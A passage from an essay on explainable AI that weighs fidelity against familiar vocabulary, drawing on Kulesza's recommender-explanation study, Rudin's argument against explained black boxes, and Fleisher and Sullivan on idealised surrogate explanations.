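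The published figures for **Claude's activations** do not cleanly separate the two losses. The autoencoders failed to rebuild 20% to 40% of the variance, but a better reconstructor might recover more from the same text. The formula also does not account for what words mean to a person, so consistently swapping descriptions would leave both losses unchanged. False wording is probably the biggest problem, since most of the specific claims researchers checked were wrong.

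### Do familiar words have to cost fidelity?

Some of the translations lose no information, such as turning a standardised elevation back into metres or merging four age columns that record one fact. Others lose information that can be restored with concepts the reader already has, such as an income threshold, debt as a share of income, or "has key or hammer". Familiarity conflicts with fidelity when familiar concepts merge cases that the model separates and no manageable combination of those concepts can separate the cases again.

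A faithful explanation may also be too long to follow. Kulesza and colleagues tested this with 17 people aged 19 to 34 who had no background in computer science. Each named five artists, then heard up to eight songs chosen by a recommender. The recommender found listeners with similar tastes among 200,000 users of the music site Last.fm, collected artists those listeners played, and used 100 decision trees to choose songs by tempo, loudness and other features.

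The researchers gave each person paper explanations that varied in soundness and completeness. They lowered soundness by replacing the 100 trees with a simpler imitation. They lowered completeness by showing fewer similar listeners and leaving out the recommender's certainty or a flow chart of the whole process.

| Soundness and completeness | Explanation of the song choice | Other information | Result |
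|---|---|---|---|
| Both high | Examples from the 100 trees | 15 listeners, certainty, flow chart | Three of the four best scores for understanding; highest trust |
| Both medium | One tree imitating the 100 | 10 listeners, certainty | Most scores near the bottom |
| High soundness, low completeness | Examples from the 100 trees | 5 listeners | Among the worst scores |
| Low soundness, high completeness | A tree with a single test | 15 listeners, certainty, flow chart | Second-best average score; the three lowest trust ratings |

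Kulesza and colleagues scored understanding from 0 to 10 by subtracting people's incorrect statements about the recommender from their correct ones. The best score was 8.4. People in the two high-completeness groups named an average of 5.5 features that the recommender used and 4.6 that it did not. The other groups averaged 4.3 features that it used and 6.3 that it did not.

Soundness alone brought little benefit. People who saw the 100-tree explanation expressed uncertainty or asked for more detail 7.0 times on average, compared with 3.3 for the others. Those who also had a flow chart looked at it about half as often as the low-soundness group. But some people who saw the single-test explanation thought it looked wrong, and one could not see why loudness kept coming up.

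The groups had only four or five members, and the researchers describe the study as qualitative. The scoring also favours the fuller explanations, because someone who sees a tree with one test is less likely to learn that the recommender combines several features. Sessions lasted up to two hours, whereas a child welfare screener has only minutes.

All four groups read about the same features, so the study varied the surrogate and the amount of detail but not the vocabulary. Its results are evidence against the assumption that people need a simplified account, at least when they know the terms and have time to read. They do not show what happens when the terms themselves lose information.

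### The case for replacing the black box

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that society should stop relying on explained black boxes for decisions that deeply affect people's lives. The argument has five premises:

1. **Black boxes are often no more accurate.** Where data come in columns with natural meanings, simple models usually do about as well. COMPAS, a proprietary score used in US bail and parole decisions, takes more than 130 factors. On data from Broward County, Florida, a list of three rules about age, sex and earlier offences had similar error rates.
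2. **"Explanations must be wrong."** If an explanation matched the black box everywhere, it could replace it. One that agrees 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and the reader doesn't know when. Even one that always agrees may use different features.
3. **Explanations leave out too much.** Rudin shows heatmaps of one dog photograph as evidence for "Siberian husky" and for "transverse flute". They look almost the same.
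4. **Black boxes are hard to combine with outside facts.** COMPAS ignores the seriousness of the current crime. A judge who cannot see inside the score may not know this, and cannot tell how far to adjust it.
5. **An explained black box is complicated to run and repair.** If each of 130 entries has a 1% chance of a typing error, about 73% of forms contain at least one. The explanation is also a second model that may need fixing.

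Rudin concludes that nobody should use a black box for certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A weaker proposal would require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task.

In the credit example, a lender whose model refuses everyone below 32,000 should use that rule openly, which would make LIME unnecessary. *Faithful to What?* (Eshbaugh, 2025) gives another reason to try a simple model first. Surrogates that closely matched a neural network's predictions could still miss the network's accuracy gains over simpler models. In several cases, they predicted the real data worse than linear models trained on it directly.

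The second premise applies to a surrogate meant to stand in for the whole model, but not to every explanation. "At 32,000 we would have accepted you" is incomplete but true, and the lender can check it by running the model. Rudin also doubts that such comparisons are enough, because the smallest useful change differs from person to person and may depend on facts outside the database. One applicant may find it easier to repay a debt, and another to earn more. These differences are a reason to offer several comparisons, but they do not make any of them false.

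The first premise requires inputs that people already understand, so a simple model does not solve a vocabulary mismatch. The screeners in Colorado had a linear model and still found its features confusing. Rudin says that interpretability depends on the field and that designers can build some forms of it into image models without losing accuracy. The knee bottleneck model is consistent with this, but the bird model made more mistakes than an ordinary network. In both, the prediction is certain to use the numbers in the explanation, but those numbers may not match the concepts they are named after. None of the cases offers an equally capable interpretable substitute for AlphaZero or Claude, though Rudin's proposal concerns neither chess nor general-purpose language models.

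### The case for useful distortion

Some philosophers reply that an explanation can be partly false and still help people understand. Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, considers the objection that the surrogate models used by methods such as LIME probably give no significant understanding, because they compute a different function from the black box and match it imperfectly. Fleisher accepts that surrogates have both faults but denies that the conclusion follows.

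The ideal gas law has both faults, since it treats gas molecules as if they did not interact and its predictions are only roughly right. Students who learn it still understand gases better. Fleisher calls such deliberate falsehoods idealisations and finds the same benefits in LIME. LIME's weighted sum is simple enough to follow. Setting a feature's weight to zero marks it as unimportant, and making small changes around one case draws attention to what an applicant might be able to alter.

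Fleisher claims only that nothing rules out understanding in principle, and concedes that explanation methods often disagree about which features matter and that adversaries can fool some of them.

Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, accepts that idealisations can succeed but argues that current methods often fail as idealisations. On one influential view, a good idealisation distorts only what makes no difference to the result. One that failed was in a Dutch model of nitrogen pollution, which assumed that deposits from roads spread only five kilometres while those from farms travelled much further. This simplified the calculation but attributed too much of the pollution to farms, and the assumption was later dropped.

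Sullivan turns this view into tests. One checks whether the explanation gives the same output as the black box for every input. Another removes the features that the explanation treats as irrelevant and checks whether the black box still makes the same decision. Sullivan reports that in one comparison the best method agreed with the black box only about 85% of the time. Sullivan knows of no experiment that applies the removal test.

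The earlier cases show why both tests matter. The bail explanations that left out race and gender nearly pass the first test, but they would fail the removal test wherever changing either feature changed the decision. The income explanation with a weight of zero fails because the model uses only income. The husky explanation should pass, since the animal made no difference.

An explanation can pass the removal test and still be unreliable. The "not bad" explanation passes because the other words make no difference, but its weight for "bad" is misleading in other reviews.

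Physicists know that the gas law breaks down at high pressure and use another equation there. As Sullivan points out, people who receive an AI explanation often don't know where its simplifications lie, which can matter a great deal. Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding surrogate explanations*, fitted simple models to a neural network's decisions within circles of different sizes around one point. The simple models generally matched the network better in smaller circles, but an explanation that covers a tiny region has little use. In one example, a feature's weight was positive in the largest circle and negative in the smaller ones. Without the size of the circle, a reader could not know which sign applied.

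The analogy with the gas law also assumes that the quantities already mean something to the reader, as pressure, volume and temperature do before anyone simplifies the relation between them. *Understanding with Toy Surrogate Models in Machine Learning* (Páez, 2024) states that very simple surrogates, such as short lists of rules, work only when the model's features represent things the user can recognise. Idealisation can therefore justify some of a surrogate's loss of fidelity when the reader knows its limits, but it can't justify a range that merges people the lender treats differently.

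### Choosing between translation, simplification and teaching

A model's units need re-expression when the reader cannot reason with them, as with pixels, activations and embedding coordinates. Sokol and Flach observe that the columns of a table often need no re-expression. If the reader knows the units but cannot follow the calculation, a shorter calculation or a single comparison will help more than new units. If an equally accurate simple model exists for a high-stakes decision, Rudin's remedy of using that model instead is better still.

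A translation into familiar concepts is good enough if it meets three conditions. First, the model must give nearly the same output for inputs with the same description, in every case where the reader will use the explanation. Second, each name must keep its usual meaning, which is the purpose of changing one feature at a time. Third, the explanation must be short enough to read in the time available.

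A designer can check the first condition without fitting a surrogate. Draw pairs of inputs that share a description, run the model on both, and take half the average squared difference between the outputs. If the inputs in each pair are independent draws from those with the same description, this estimates the vocabulary loss:

$$\mathrm{Var}(f(X)\mid h(X)=z) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(f(X)-f(X'))^2 \mid h(X)=h(X')=z\big].$$

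In the income range, 112 of every 225 pairs would contain one refusal and one acceptance, and half of that fraction is again 56/225. The inputs must resemble the cases that readers will face. A lender that sampled only incomes between 33,000 and 40,000 would find no loss, even though its explanation still used the range "between 25,000 and 40,000".

If the estimate is high, the designer should first try dividing the reader's existing concepts more finely or combining them. Teaching a new concept makes sense when this doesn't help, the concept will come up again, and the reader has the background and time to learn it. Grandmasters meet these conditions, but an applicant for a €10 phone contract does not. A true comparison with the nearest case that would be accepted would be more useful to the applicant than a lesson in credit modelling. Similarly, an eye doctor might learn a new sign that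 a patient has no reason to learn.

The learner then needs a test on new examples, preferably against a comparison group that did not study the concept. When neither translation nor teaching will work in time, the explainer should tell the reader that the available terms cannot explain the decision, as the game system does when no concept on its list fits.
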